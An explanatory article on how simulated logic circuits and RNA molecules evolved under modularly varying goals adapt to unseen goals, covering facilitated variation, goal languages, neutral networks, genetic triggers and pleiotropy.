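# How networks evolved under structured changing goals adapt to goals they have never met

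## The claim and the ideas needed to understand it

Evolvability is the capacity of organisms to produce heritable variation that is useful in future environments. Some populations are highly evolvable, such as microbes that become resistant to drugs and viruses that change fast enough to evade vaccines (Cowing, 2025, *How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving*). According to *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), a central question of biology is why natural organisms are so evolvable.

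It is hard to explain how natural selection could produce organisms whose mutations tend to be useful later, because selection acts only on present performance. How many offspring an organism leaves depends on how well it does in the environment where it lives. A genetic arrangement that would help in some later environment gives it no advantage now, and may be a disadvantage if it requires extra genes. Yet random mutations in living things produce coherent, workable changes more often than one would expect from random damage to a complicated machine.

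In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules in environments whose goals kept changing but could always be broken down into the same parts. They reported that these populations adapted faster to some goals they had never met than populations that had evolved in unchanging environments. The researchers interpreted this as evolution learning the regularities of past environments.

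### Simulated evolution in one small example

Suppose a circuit has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and must compute XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The circuit can be built only from NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

A string of bits records which gates in a circuit feed which others. This string is the genotype, the heritable description that mutates. The phenotype, the structure or behavior on which selection acts, is the circuit and the function it computes. A mutation flips a bit, which may change a connection between gates.

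Fitness is the share of input combinations for which a network gives the right output. If the goal is to compute the XOR of two inputs, there are four combinations. A single NAND gate gives the right output for three of them and fails only when both inputs are 0, so its fitness is 0.75. Four NAND gates, wired correctly, give the right output for all four, so their fitness is 1.

A genetic algorithm finds that wiring by trial and error. It starts from a population of random bit strings, scores the circuit each string specifies, gives high-scoring strings more copies in the next generation, flips a few bits in the copies at random, and repeats. No step uses information about what the task will be later.

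Suppose two circuits both compute XOR perfectly, and so have equal fitness, but are wired differently. Most single-bit changes to the first genotype might produce broken circuits with a constant output, while one such change to the second might produce a circuit that computes EQ, which outputs 1 when the inputs agree. If the environment later selects for EQ, the second circuit is one mutation away from computing it. A genotype's phenotypic neighborhood is the set of all phenotypes it can reach by one point mutation, and two genotypes with the same current fitness can have very different neighborhoods.

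Parter and colleagues divide evolvability into variability, the capacity to generate new phenotypes, and the fitness of those phenotypes in future environments. They note that most earlier studies measured only variability. A circuit whose mutants compute a hundred different functions would score well on that measure even if all of those functions were useless.

### Facilitated variation

The theory behind the simulations came from cell and developmental biology. Marc Kirschner of Harvard Medical School and John Gerhart of the University of California, Berkeley, set it out in a 2005 book and called it facilitated variation. In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, Gerhart and Kirschner (2007) argue that changes in DNA are random, as in the standard account, but that the variation becomes biased when an animal's development turns those changes into changes in anatomy or physiology.

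Gerhart and Kirschner begin with how little of animals' underlying machinery has changed. About 79% of mouse genes have sequences that animals or their single-celled ancestors already had before the Cambrian period, more than half a billion years ago. These conserved core components include the proteins that copy DNA, move cells and carry signals between them. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that most traits that have evolved since then came from changes in regulation, meaning when, where and how strongly the old components act. They also argue that the conserved processes have properties that make regulatory change unusually productive, even though conservation leaves fewer places where a useful mutation could fall, since most mutations in the sequences that encode working proteins do harm.

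One such property is weak regulatory linkage, in which a signal sets off a response that the receiving system can already produce in full but normally suppresses. The signal lifts the suppression and need not carry any information about the response. The vertebrate nervous system develops this way. A small group of cells in the embryo, the organizer, causes nearby cells to become nervous tissue by secreting a few inhibitors. These block a signal that the nearby cells use to suppress their own neural development. Biologists in the 1920s had supposed that the organizer must send detailed instructions. Signals this simple are easy to replace. In some fish and reptiles, temperature or crowding determines sex, while in others a chromosome does, but the machinery that then builds a male or a female is similar in both.

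Exploratory processes produce many outcomes, often at random, and keep the few that some other agent stabilizes. For example, more nerve fibers grow out of the central nervous system than are needed. Those that happen to reach a muscle receive a protein that preserves them, and the rest shrink back. Because of such processes, a forelimb can evolve into a wing without a separate matching mutation in each tissue. If a mutation lengthens the bones, the muscle cells take up positions relative to the new bones, the nerves reach the muscles, and blood vessels grow toward whatever tissue is short of oxygen.

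At a middle stage of development, an insect embryo consists of about 100 compartments, and a vertebrate embryo of perhaps 200, each with its own active regulatory genes. The same kind of bone-forming cell therefore makes ribs in the chest and none in the neck. Compartments keep changes local, which reduces pleiotropy, the effect of one mutation on several traits or modules.

Gerhart and Kirschner illustrate these ideas with the beaks of Darwin's finches. Some species on the Galápagos have massive beaks that work like nutcrackers, and others have small ones that work like forceps. Clifford Tabin's group compared embryos of a large-beaked and a small-beaked species and found that the tissue that forms the beak makes a signaling protein, Bmp, earlier and in larger amounts in the large-beaked one. The group then added Bmp to the same tissue in chicken embryos, which normally grow a small pointed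 beak. The chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the head properly. A reader of Darwin might have expected such a change to take a long series of small mutations in the upper beak, lower beak, skull and head muscles, with selection keeping all the parts in step. A second protein, calmodulin, had a similar effect on length. Longer beaks had more of it, and raising it in chicks made their beaks longer.

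So a change in the quantity of one protein can reshape many parts at once and leave them working together. Mutations at many places in the genome could produce that change, because the strength of the Bmp signal depends on how much protein the cells make, secrete and break down, and on its receptors and antagonists. The chick experiment is good evidence for this mechanism but weaker evidence about the history of the finches, because the experimenters altered chickens and only compared finches. It also doesn't address how a developmental system that can be adjusted through one protein arose.

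Gerhart and Kirschner think that facilitated variation arose as a by-product. Robustness, weak linkage and similar features probably spread because they kept an individual's cells working under fluctuating conditions, and they then happened to make evolutionary change easier. This account is attractive mainly because it doesn't require selection for future benefit. But it is a verbal argument, and we can't tell from it which histories of selection would produce more or less facilitated variation, or toward which phenotypes the variation would be biased. Parter and colleagues therefore treated the origin of such designs as an open question, which they could study by simulating similar populations with different histories and comparing the mutants.

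### Goals made of subgoals

In this research a goal is the target function or form that defines fitness in one environment, and a subgoal is a component of a goal that can recur in other goals. A typical goal for a circuit with four inputs is

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z).

The goal contains two XOR subgoals and an OR that combines their results. Parter and colleagues suggest that natural environments have a similar structure. An animal that moves to a new habitat must still digest food, avoid predators and reproduce, though the details of these tasks and their combination differ. Similarly, a cell in any tissue must stick to its neighbors and respond to signals.

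In fixed-goal evolution, the usual comparison, the goal never changes. Under modularly varying goals, the goal changes over time, but every goal combines the same subgoals. In the example, the OR might become an AND and then change back some generations later.

Such a switch reverses the correct output for 8 of the 16 input combinations, so a circuit that was perfect for the old goal falls to a fitness of 0.5. A switch to a random function would also reverse about half of the outputs on average. But more of the old circuit remains useful after the change from OR to AND, because both XORs are still needed, whereas a random function would usually need neither.

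Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that fixed goals typically lead to compact circuits with tangled wiring, while modularly varying goals lead to modular circuits, in which a distinct group of gates handles each subgoal and a few mutations rewire the circuit when the goal switches. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found that populations starting from random genomes could reach a goal in far fewer generations if the goal kept switching in this modular way than if it stayed fixed, and that the speedup was larger for harder goals. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) quantified both findings in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. A typical fixed-goal circuit had 10 gates and its modular counterpart had 11. The speedup in logic circuits (generations needed under a fixed goal divided by generations needed under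 varying goals) grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the fixed-goal time, so a goal that took ten times as long to reach had about five times the speedup.

Switching between unrelated random goals usually produced no modular structure and rarely sped up evolution. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, modularity appears only at certain rates of switching and can fail to appear in other kinds of network, and nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way. Parter and colleagues found that the workable rates in their models span several orders of magnitude, so the rate may be the less serious limitation. Modular networks can also evolve without modularly changing goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson obtained modular and more evolvable networks by penalizing connections.

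In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Kashtan describes the main idea as organisms learning, in their genome, the subgoals that different environments share. "Learning" here means that genomes accumulate information over many generations of mutation and selection; individual circuits do not learn. The 2005 and 2007 results concern the structure of the evolved circuits and how long populations took to reach goals in the set they evolved under. They do not establish that the accumulated information helps with goals outside that set, so that question needs a separate test.

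### Memory, generalization and a general rise in adaptability

Consider a population that has spent thousands of generations on three goals:

- (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)
- (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)
- (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z)

A population evolved under changing goals shows memory if it adapts to a goal its lineage has already met faster than a fixed-goal population can reach that goal. Memory can be as simple as a genome being one mutation away from each of three old solutions, even if those solutions have no parts in common.

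Generalization is faster adaptation to goals that the lineage has not met. This is the more interesting claim, and it needs some statement of which unmet goals should benefit, since no history could prepare a lineage for everything. Parter and colleagues answer with a goal language, the set of all goals that share the decomposition of the past goals. For the circuits, a goal belongs to the language if a circuit can compute it in two stages. One function, g, reduces x and y to a single bit, and another, h, does the same for w and z. A third function, f, then combines the two bits:

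f(g(x, y), h(w, z)).

There are 65,536 possible functions of four binary inputs. Only 520 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, have this form, and that figure includes trivial cases such as a constant output.

An unseen goal can be new in different ways within the language. The population above has met both EQ subgoals of (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z), but never together, so this is a new-combination goal. Replacing one XOR with AND, which the population has never had to compute on a pair of inputs, gives a novel-module goal, with one new subgoal among familiar ones. Success on a novel-module goal would be more impressive, because the lineage could not reach it by rearranging parts it already had.

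A population might also do better on unseen goals because it has become faster at adapting to any goal, which a higher mutation rate can cause. ScienceAlert's *New evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving* describes simulations by Bhaskar Kumawat and colleagues at the University of Michigan in which a shift in mutation rate was one of two routes to greater evolvability. This general adaptability need not involve any information about the structure of past goals. Testing the population on goals outside the language can detect it. If the advantage persists on those goals, the population has become faster at adapting in general. If it disappears, the advantage depends on structure that the new goals share with the old ones. Parter and colleagues ran this control with random goals and found no advantage.

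Here, "generalization" means adapting to a new goal, which has its own complete table of correct outputs. It is measured by how quickly a genotype's descendants come to satisfy that goal. In machine learning, the word usually refers to handling new inputs for one task, as when a program trained on some photographs of cats must recognize cats in others. There are no new inputs to test the circuits on, because their fitness already covers all 16 input combinations.

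Two more terms from machine learning apply here if we treat each goal as a case. Overfitting is fitting past cases so closely that performance on new cases of the same kind falls. A lineage would overfit if becoming very good at switching among its three old goals made it slower to reach other goals in the same language. Regularization is a penalty or disturbance that discourages overfitting. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested two kinds in simulated evolution, noise in the environment and a penalty on connections between developing traits.

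## Tests of unseen goals in simulated circuits and RNA molecules

Parter and colleagues tested whether evolving under changing goals helps populations adapt to goals they have never met. They compared two populations that performed equally well on the same goal but had different histories. One had evolved toward that goal throughout. The other had evolved under modularly varying goals, and the researchers took it at the end of a period in which it was evolving toward the shared goal. They then gave both populations a new goal and tracked the best fitness in each population, generation by generation. Because both started from the same performance, any difference in how fast they adapted has to come from how their members were built or from the variety among them.

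### The two simulated systems

Each circuit had four inputs, one output and up to 12 NAND gates, wired according to a 104-bit genome. Gates could feed back into earlier gates or into themselves. Fitness was the share of the 16 input combinations that gave the correct output. Each population of 5,000 circuits evolved for 100,000 generations. A circuit's chance of leaving copies rose exponentially with its fitness. The program recombined pairs of genomes with probability 0.5 and then flipped each bit with probability 0.7/104, so an offspring carried 0.7 mutations on average. The main conclusions generally held without recombination too.

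The other system was RNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide (A, C, G and U). Some nucleotides bind to one another, so the chain folds back on itself. Where two stretches pair up they form a stem, and the unpaired nucleotides at the end of the stem form a loop. A stem and its loop together make a hairpin. The genotype is the sequence, 76 nucleotides long in the main example, and the phenotype is the secondary structure, meaning the pattern of which nucleotides pair with which. A standard folding program predicted the most stable structure for each sequence. Fitness was

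F = 1 − d/B,

where B is the length of the sequence and d is a distance that counts the edits needed to turn its structure into the target structure. A 76-nucleotide molecule at a distance of 19 from the target therefore has a fitness of 0.75. Populations held 500 molecules and also evolved for 100,000 generations, without recombination.

The main RNA target was the cloverleaf shape of a yeast transfer RNA, one of the molecules that carry amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery. It has three modules: two plain hairpins and one hairpin with a bulge. Under modularly varying goals the target moved between the full cloverleaf and three variants, each with one hairpin opened into an unpaired loop. In the circuits the target moved among the three goals of the earlier example,

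- G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)
- G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)
- G3 = (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z)

or among similar sets. In both systems a switch came every 20 generations and changed one module at a time.

With these settings, in a population of 5,000 nearly identical circuits, each of the 104 possible single-bit changes occurs about 34 times per generation. A particular pair of changes occurs in the same offspring about once every four or five generations, and a particular set of three about once every 650. So a lineage can reliably solve a new goal within one 20-generation period if the solution is one or two mutations away. If the solution is three or more away, the lineage will usually miss it unless some of the intermediate steps raise fitness. Repeated switching therefore favors genomes very close to solutions for the other goals, though the fitness formula does not directly reward this closeness.

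### What one switch does to a circuit

In this example, a circuit computes G1 perfectly when the goal changes to G2, which replaces one XOR with EQ. The 16 input combinations fall into four groups of four, according to whether x and y differ and whether w and z differ.

| x and y | w and z | Output for G1 | Output for G2 | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| agree | differ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
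| differ | agree | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| agree | agree | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The two goals agree whenever w and z differ, because the OR then gives 1 whatever the values of x and y. They disagree on the other eight input combinations, so a perfect circuit for G1 scores 0.5 on G2.

A circuit that always outputs 1 would do better, scoring 0.75 because it gives the right answer for 12 of the 16 input combinations under either goal. Raw fitness is therefore a poor measure of how much of the problem a population has solved, and a population might get stuck at a halfway solution like this circuit, which computes nothing. Parter and colleagues instead plotted a normalized fitness, which equals 0 when the best individual is only as good as the best one expected in a random population of the same size, and 1 when the best individual is perfect.

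### Which unseen goals belong to the goal language

The count of 520 functions in the circuits' goal language follows from their form, f(g(x, y), h(w, z)).

Of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, two are constant, which leaves 14 choices for g. These form seven pairs of opposites, such as XOR and EQ. Swapping one member of a pair for the other produces no new goals, because f can reverse the signal it receives. So g can sort the combinations of x and y into two classes in seven distinct ways, and h can likewise sort its inputs in seven. Ten of the 16 possible choices for f depend on both of its inputs. This gives 7 × 7 × 10 = 490 goals that use both input pairs. Another 28 use only one pair, and two are constant.

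The circuits evolved under goals from a small part of this set. Parter and colleagues built each goal by applying XOR or EQ to each pair and joining the results with AND or OR, which gives only eight different functions.

A goal can consist of familiar subgoals and still fall outside the language. An example is

(x XOR w) OR (y XOR z),

which has the same two XORs and the same OR as G1 but pairs the inputs differently. To see that it has no decomposition of the required form, fix x and y and look at what remains to be computed from w and z.

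| x, y | What the goal then requires |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | w OR z |
| 0, 1 | w OR (NOT z) |
| 1, 0 | (NOT w) OR z |
| 1, 1 | (NOT w) OR (NOT z) |

These are four different functions. In the language, f receives only one bit about x and y, g(x, y), which can distinguish only two cases. G1 passes the same check because it requires only two functions, w XOR z when x and y agree and a constant 1 when they differ.

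Similarity between truth tables also does not reliably show whether a goal belongs to the language. The regrouped goal is outside the language but differs from G1 on only four of the 16 input combinations, so a perfect G1 circuit scores 0.75 on it. The same circuit scores 0.5 on G2, which belongs to the language.

For RNA, the language consists of structures whose modules fold independently and occupy the same stretches of the sequence as the modules of the past targets. A structure with a hairpin joining the first stretch to the third would be outside the language. In both systems, the language specifies that goals have parts and also which pieces of the input or sequence belong together.

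### Return to old goals

Within a few thousand generations, circuits and molecules evolving under modularly varying goals could adapt to each change of goal very quickly, often in a single generation. Each adaptation usually took only one or two mutations, even though it changed the phenotype greatly, by an entire hairpin or about half of a truth table.

Parter and colleagues then took populations that had evolved toward the fixed goal G1 and suddenly gave them G2 or G3. These populations needed about a dozen times more generations than the populations with a varying history, and about five times more mutations on average. The researchers ran 30 simulations for each history and found similar results for all six circuit goals and for five other RNA structures.

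This tests memory, because only the fixed-goal populations had never met G2 and G3. It still shows that shared subgoals alone don't make adaptation fast. A fixed-goal circuit for G1 computes a function made of two XORs and an OR, and G2 differs only in replacing one XOR with EQ. But if the circuit's gates mix the two XOR computations, as they usually do after fixed-goal evolution, changing a few connections can't turn one XOR into EQ without disturbing the rest.

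### Adaptation to goals absent from the history

Parter and colleagues tried two kinds of unseen goal, and new-combination goals were the easier kind. They used four in the RNA system, which fits the design because three modules that can each be open or closed allow eight structures, and the lineage had already met four of them. Populations that had evolved under varying goals reached the new structures faster than populations that had evolved under a fixed goal.

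The researchers also had the two kinds of population compete directly. They put equal numbers of genomes from each into one population, set a new-combination goal, and recorded whose descendants took over. In RNA, the descendants of genomes from the varying history won about 68% of the runs, or about 82 of 120, with 30 runs for each of the four goals. If the runs were independent, two evenly matched sides would produce a result that lopsided far less than once in a thousand attempts. In the circuits, descendants of genomes from the varying history won about 75% of the runs.

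Parter and colleagues made novel-module goals by replacing one of G1's XORs or its OR with a different two-input function, such as AND or NOR in place of an XOR. They tested 20 such goals. Circuits with a varying history adapted significantly faster and won about 70% of the competitions. Their advantage was larger for harder goals, meaning those that take more generations to solve from scratch. But in RNA, the researchers found no significant difference between the two histories.

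This contrast may come partly from how each system can meet a modular goal. As Parter and colleagues point out, any RNA molecule that folds into three separate hairpins is modular by definition, whatever its history. A circuit can compute a modular function with or without modular wiring, and modular wirings are much rarer. Evolving under varying goals therefore changes a circuit's structure more than an RNA molecule's. A simple mechanism could explain the success on the new RNA combinations. If each hairpin has become easy to open and close, then any arrangement of open and closed hairpins is easy to reach, including the four that never occurred. This generalization is useful, but it doesn't help form a new kind of module.

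A crude model helps compare the win rates on unseen goals with the speedup on old ones. Suppose each side waits for a decisive mutant that appears at a constant rate per generation, and whichever side finds one first takes over. A 70% win rate then means that one side finds such mutants a little over twice as fast as the other, and a 75% win rate means three times as fast. A twelvefold difference, like the one for old goals, would give a win rate of about 92%. Generalization was real but, by this estimate, considerably weaker than memory. Fixed-goal genomes still won between a quarter and a third of the contests.

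As a control for general adaptability, the researchers used 35 goals outside the language. They generated random truth tables and chose ones about as difficult as the novel-module goals, so that a difference in difficulty could not explain a missing advantage. Populations with the two histories showed no significant difference in speed, and each was equally likely to take over when they competed.

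This control also indicates that the fixed-goal circuits were not generally worse at adapting, since they did no worse than the varying-goal circuits on the random goals. The advantage of the varying history therefore depends on something that the modular goals share and the random ones lack.

### Switching between goals that share no structure

Any changing environment might have had the same effect. A change of goal can dislodge a population from a solution that is better than nearby solutions but far from perfect. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, describes this as an explanation for why populations under varying goals reach solutions sooner. This explanation does not require the goals to be modular.

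Parter and colleagues evolved populations that switched between non-modular goals. When the goals were chosen randomly, the usual outcome was confusion, in which evolution found no good solution from which a population could adapt quickly to either goal. But some pairs of non-modular goals have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that switched between such goals evolved to adapt rapidly to each switch, without acquiring a modular phenotype. These populations generally adapted very poorly to goals they had never met.

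So a lineage can have memory of old goals without generalizing to new ones, and the dozenfold advantage on old goals is not evidence that it has learned a rule.

The comparison is not entirely even. Experimenters can set new goals related to the old ones after modular switching, but Parter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose such goals after switching between two unrelated functions. Populations evolved under unrelated functions therefore do poorly on new goals partly because there are no related goals to test them on.

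### How far the inference goes

Parter and colleagues based their statistics only on simulations that reached a perfect solution within 100,000 generations. This could distort the comparison if one kind of population failed more often than the other, but it is probably a minor problem, because they report similar conclusions when they analyzed all runs. Population size is a bigger concern, because 5,000 circuits and 500 molecules were about the smallest populations in which many of the effects appeared. The effects seemed to persist in larger populations but may not appear in smaller ones.

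The systems are also tiny. According to *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, no circuit with fewer than 11 NAND gates can compute (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z), a close relative of the goals used here. With a limit of 12 gates, a genome has no room for a separate circuit for each past goal. It can respond quickly to several goals only by using most of the same gates for all of them, and this reuse also helps with new combinations. A much larger genome might hold several complete solutions and a switch to choose among them, which would help greatly with past goals but little with new ones. The 2008 experiments therefore leave open whether the results hold in larger systems. Later work, including *How evolution learns to generalise*, applied the idea to simulated gene-regulatory networks.

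A deeper difficulty is that the experimenters defined the goal language themselves, building both the past goals and the test goals from XOR, EQ and OR on fixed pairs of inputs. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review of what makes living and engineered systems adaptable, argues that the evolved solutions do not adapt easily to unseen goals unless those goals keep the constrained structure of the earlier ones. It also argues that the relatedness of tasks depends on how similar the processes that solve them are, so it can hardly be measured rigorously in advance. This was not an obstacle in the simulations because the researchers knew how they had built the goals. But a biologist studying a natural population would have to infer the goal language from the history of the environment before predicting which new conditions the population could handle.

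Even in the circuits, a goal's kind of novelty depends on how the goal is written. For a lineage that has met G1, G2 and G3, (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) looks like a new-combination goal. But the same function can be written as (x XOR y) NAND (w XOR z), which has two familiar XORs and a new combining function, and so counts as a novel-module goal. The truth table is the same, so the goal is equally difficult for the population under either description.

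The reported tests also left out most of the language. Novel-module goals are close to the goals the lineage had already evolved under. Of the 490 goals that use both input pairs, 360 use neither XOR nor EQ on either pair. A lineage that had evolved only with XOR and EQ subgoals would need two new subgoals for any of these, and sometimes a new combining function. An advantage on these goals would be much better evidence that the lineage had acquired the form f(g(x, y), h(w, z)) itself, because an advantage on goals with one new subgoal could come from keeping two familiar modules intact while a third changes.

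Testing the regrouped goal (x XOR w) OR (y XOR z) would separate two further explanations of the results. A history of varying goals may give a lineage XOR modules that it can apply to any inputs, in which case it should have an advantage on the regrouped goal. Or the history may give the lineage a fixed arrangement that pairs x with y and w with z, where only the operations on those pairs are easy to change. The lineage should then have little or no advantage. Tests on random goals could not separate these explanations, because a random truth table usually has neither the familiar operations nor the familiar pairs.

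The main text of the 2008 article does not describe such a test. The wiring gives some reason to expect the second result. In the usual four-gate XOR, each input feeds two gates, so exchanging y and w between two XOR modules requires changing four connections, whereas turning a circuit for one past goal into a circuit for another took one or two mutations.

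## How the evolved circuits and molecules store past goals

When a goal switched, circuits and RNA molecules with a varying history usually needed only one or two mutations to adapt. To find out why, Parter and colleagues compared the phenotypic neighborhoods produced by the two histories, searched for genome positions that changed along with the goal, and measured how far a mutation's effects spread.

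### What lies one mutation away

In both the circuits and the RNA molecules, genomes evolved under varying goals had neighbors, genomes one mutation away, with high fitness for past goals. The neighbors of fixed-goal genomes were significantly less fit for those goals. The researchers searched each evolved genome's neighbors for the one with the highest fitness for a goal other than the current one. A circuit has 104 neighbors, one for each bit of its genome, and a 76-nucleotide RNA molecule has 228, because each nucleotide can change into any of three others. The baseline genomes solved the same current goal but came from a search algorithm instead of simulated evolution.

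When a mutation changed what a circuit computed, the new function was more likely to belong to the goal language if the circuit had evolved under changing goals. The researchers did not find this effect in RNA.

A circuit built by hand shows how one design can have both properties. Four NAND gates compute x XOR y in the usual way, and a fifth inverts the result to give x EQ y. Another five gates do the same for w and z. An eleventh gate receives the two EQ signals and outputs 0 only when both are 1, so the whole circuit computes G1, (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). Moving one of the last gate's two input wires to a different gate in the x, y module changes the function:

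| Source of the wire | Signal it carries | Function of the whole circuit | Status for a lineage that has met G1, G2 and G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth gate | x EQ y | (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z) | Past goal G1 |
| Fourth gate | x XOR y | (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z) | Past goal G2 |
| First gate | x NAND y | (x AND y) OR (w XOR z) | Novel-module goal |
| Second gate | (NOT x) OR y | (x AND NOT y) OR (w XOR z) | Novel-module goal |

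Every gate in the module computes a function of x and y alone, so the result stays in the goal language whichever gate feeds the last one. In a tangled circuit, some gates mix signals from both pairs of inputs, and rewiring can easily produce a function outside the language. Whether moving a wire takes one mutation or several depends on how the genome numbers the gates. Some subgoals also take more changes to reach. For example, replacing the first XOR with NOR would require feeding the last gate the signal x OR y, which none of the five gates supplies.

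### The center and the edge of a neutral network

Many genotypes produce the same phenotype. A neutral network is a set of such genotypes connected by neutral mutations, which leave the phenotype unchanged. While the goal stays the same, a population can move across this network without losing fitness, but it doesn't spread out evenly. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen work out mathematically where it gathers.

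In their model, all genotypes on the network are equally fit and all others are much less fit. Genotypes still differ in how many of their mutants stay on the network. A genotype with many neutral neighbors loses fewer of its offspring to harmful mutations, so its descendants become more common even though it has no advantage itself. At equilibrium, the shares of the population satisfy

ρP(s) = the sum of P(t) over all neutral neighbors t of s,

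where P(s) is the share of the population at genotype s. The constant ρ is the same for every genotype and equals the number of neutral neighbors that an average individual has.

Suppose a network has one central genotype with four neutral neighbors, each connected only to the center. A population spread evenly over the five genotypes would average 1.6 neutral neighbors. The equation instead puts a third of the population at the center and a sixth at each of the others. The four outer shares add up to two thirds, which is twice the central share, so ρ is 2.

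Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on a neutral network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 nucleotides long. Each sequence had 54 single mutants, of which between 1 and 24 were neutral, with an average of 12.0. The theory predicted an average of 15.7 neutral mutants per individual in an evolving population, and simulated populations converged on that value from different starting points. At a mutation rate of 0.5 per copy, a sequence with 24 neutral mutants keeps 72% of its copies on the network, and a sequence with one keeps 51%. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* reports that, on the network of a similarly short RNA structure, a population's equilibrium density varied by seven orders of magnitude between core and periphery.

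Populations concentrate in this way only if population size times mutation rate is well above 1. In the 2008 simulations, this product was about 3,500 for circuits and 350 for RNA. According to *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, the same principle applies to networks of genes as well as to folding molecules.

Fixed-goal populations therefore move toward the center of the neutral network, where many mutations have no effect. Parter and colleagues confirmed that their fixed-goal genomes were more robust to mutation and had less varied neighborhoods. This pattern holds in RNA generally. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* found that highly robust genotypes had low evolvability in a sample of a million sequences.

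Populations evolved under varying goals seemed to sit near the edge of their neutral network closest to the neutral networks of past goals. The 20 generations between switches leave little time to drift back to the center. Meyers, Ancel and Lachmann (2005), in *Evolution of Genetic Potential*, had already described a heightened sensitivity to mutation that makes rapid evolution possible. In their mathematical model, this sensitivity evolved when environmental variability was intermediate. Less variable environments led to genetic robustness, and more variable ones led to organisms that were flexible within their lifetimes.

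### Genetic triggers

A genetic trigger is a genome position where a small mutation switches a module between prepared states. To find triggers, Parter and colleagues looked for positions whose content followed the goal. For a position X and a goal T they calculated the mutual information

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

H(X) is the entropy of the position, meaning the uncertainty about its content when the goal is unknown. H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once the goal is known. For a bit that equals 1 with probability p,

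H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 if the bit never varies and 1 if both values are equally common.

Suppose that a population spends half its time under each of two goals, and consider four positions in its genomes:

| Position | Genomes with a 1 under the first goal | Genomes with a 1 under the second goal | Entropy, goal unknown | Entropy, goal known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
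| Perfect trigger | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Imperfect trigger | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unconstrained | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always needed | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score therefore doesn't measure how important a position is. The circuit may fail without the bit in the last row, but that bit contains no information about which goal is current.

In one circuit evolved under G1, G2 and G3, two of the 104 positions stood out. Position 31 helped the circuit adapt to G2, and position 28 helped it adapt to G3. At least two positions were needed because one bit can't distinguish three goals. During evolution, the mutual information gradually concentrated in a few such positions.

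Two triggers with two settings each allow four combinations, and only three correspond to past goals. If the triggers act independently, the fourth combination computes (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z), a new-combination goal. This holds in the hand-built circuit, where moving both of the last gate's wires to the XOR signals gives this function. Neither change is useful alone, because G1, G2 and G3 all score 0.5 on the new goal. But a particular pair of mutations arises every few generations, so the solution would be easy to find. This could explain some of the advantage on new-combination goals. It probably does not describe every evolved circuit, since lineages with a varying history would then be expected to win more than the 75% of contests they won.

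In RNA the information was spread over more positions, but triggers still stood out. They lay inside the module they affected, usually in the stem of a hairpin. A hairpin closes if pairing in the stem releases more energy than is needed to bend the chain into a loop. In a simplified example with invented numbers, bending the loop takes 5 units of energy and each pair releases 1.5. A stem of four pairs releases 6, so the hairpin closes. If a mutation breaks one pair, the stem releases only 4.5 and the hairpin opens. A mutation that restores the pair closes it again. A stem of seven pairs would still release 9 after losing one, so the hairpin would stay closed. A single nucleotide can therefore act as a switch only if the rest of the stem releases about as much energy as the loop needs.

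Heat alone should then sometimes make a molecule change shape. Parter and colleagues examined the structures within 5 kT of the most stable one, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. A structure at that limit occurs about 1/150 as often as the most stable one. In molecules that evolved under varying goals, these structures included some that were highly fit for past goals. Those in molecules that evolved under a fixed goal were significantly less fit for the same goals. The researchers predict that other disturbances, such as random fluctuations in the number of molecules in a cell, would also push highly evolvable organisms toward potentially useful forms.

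They regard triggers as a simple case of weak regulatory linkage. The comparison works best for RNA. Gerhart and Kirschner's simplest example is an allosteric protein, which switches between an active and an inactive shape by itself. A regulatory molecule binds more strongly to one shape, making it more common, but contributes nothing to the activity. A trigger nucleotide similarly stabilizes one of two shapes that the rest of the sequence already allows. However, a regulatory molecule can act many times during an organism's life, while a trigger changes only by mutation.

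### How far the effects of a mutation spread

A prepared switch is of little use if flipping it damages the rest of the system. Parter and colleagues therefore mutated each position and measured the effect on the module containing it and on the other modules. In circuits, they compared every gate's output before and after the mutation, over all input combinations. In RNA, they compared the pattern of paired and unpaired nucleotides. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means everything did.

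| Median effect of a mutation | Fixed goal | Varying goals | Range among other solutions of G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, within the module | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Circuits, on other modules | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 |
| RNA, within the module | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| RNA, on other modules | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.01 to 0.19 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one between RNA modules. Circuits changed mainly in pleiotropy, which fell by three quarters, while RNA changed mainly within modules, where the effect of a mutation rose by more than a quarter. RNA hairpins fold largely independently whatever their history, so evolution had less pleiotropy to remove.

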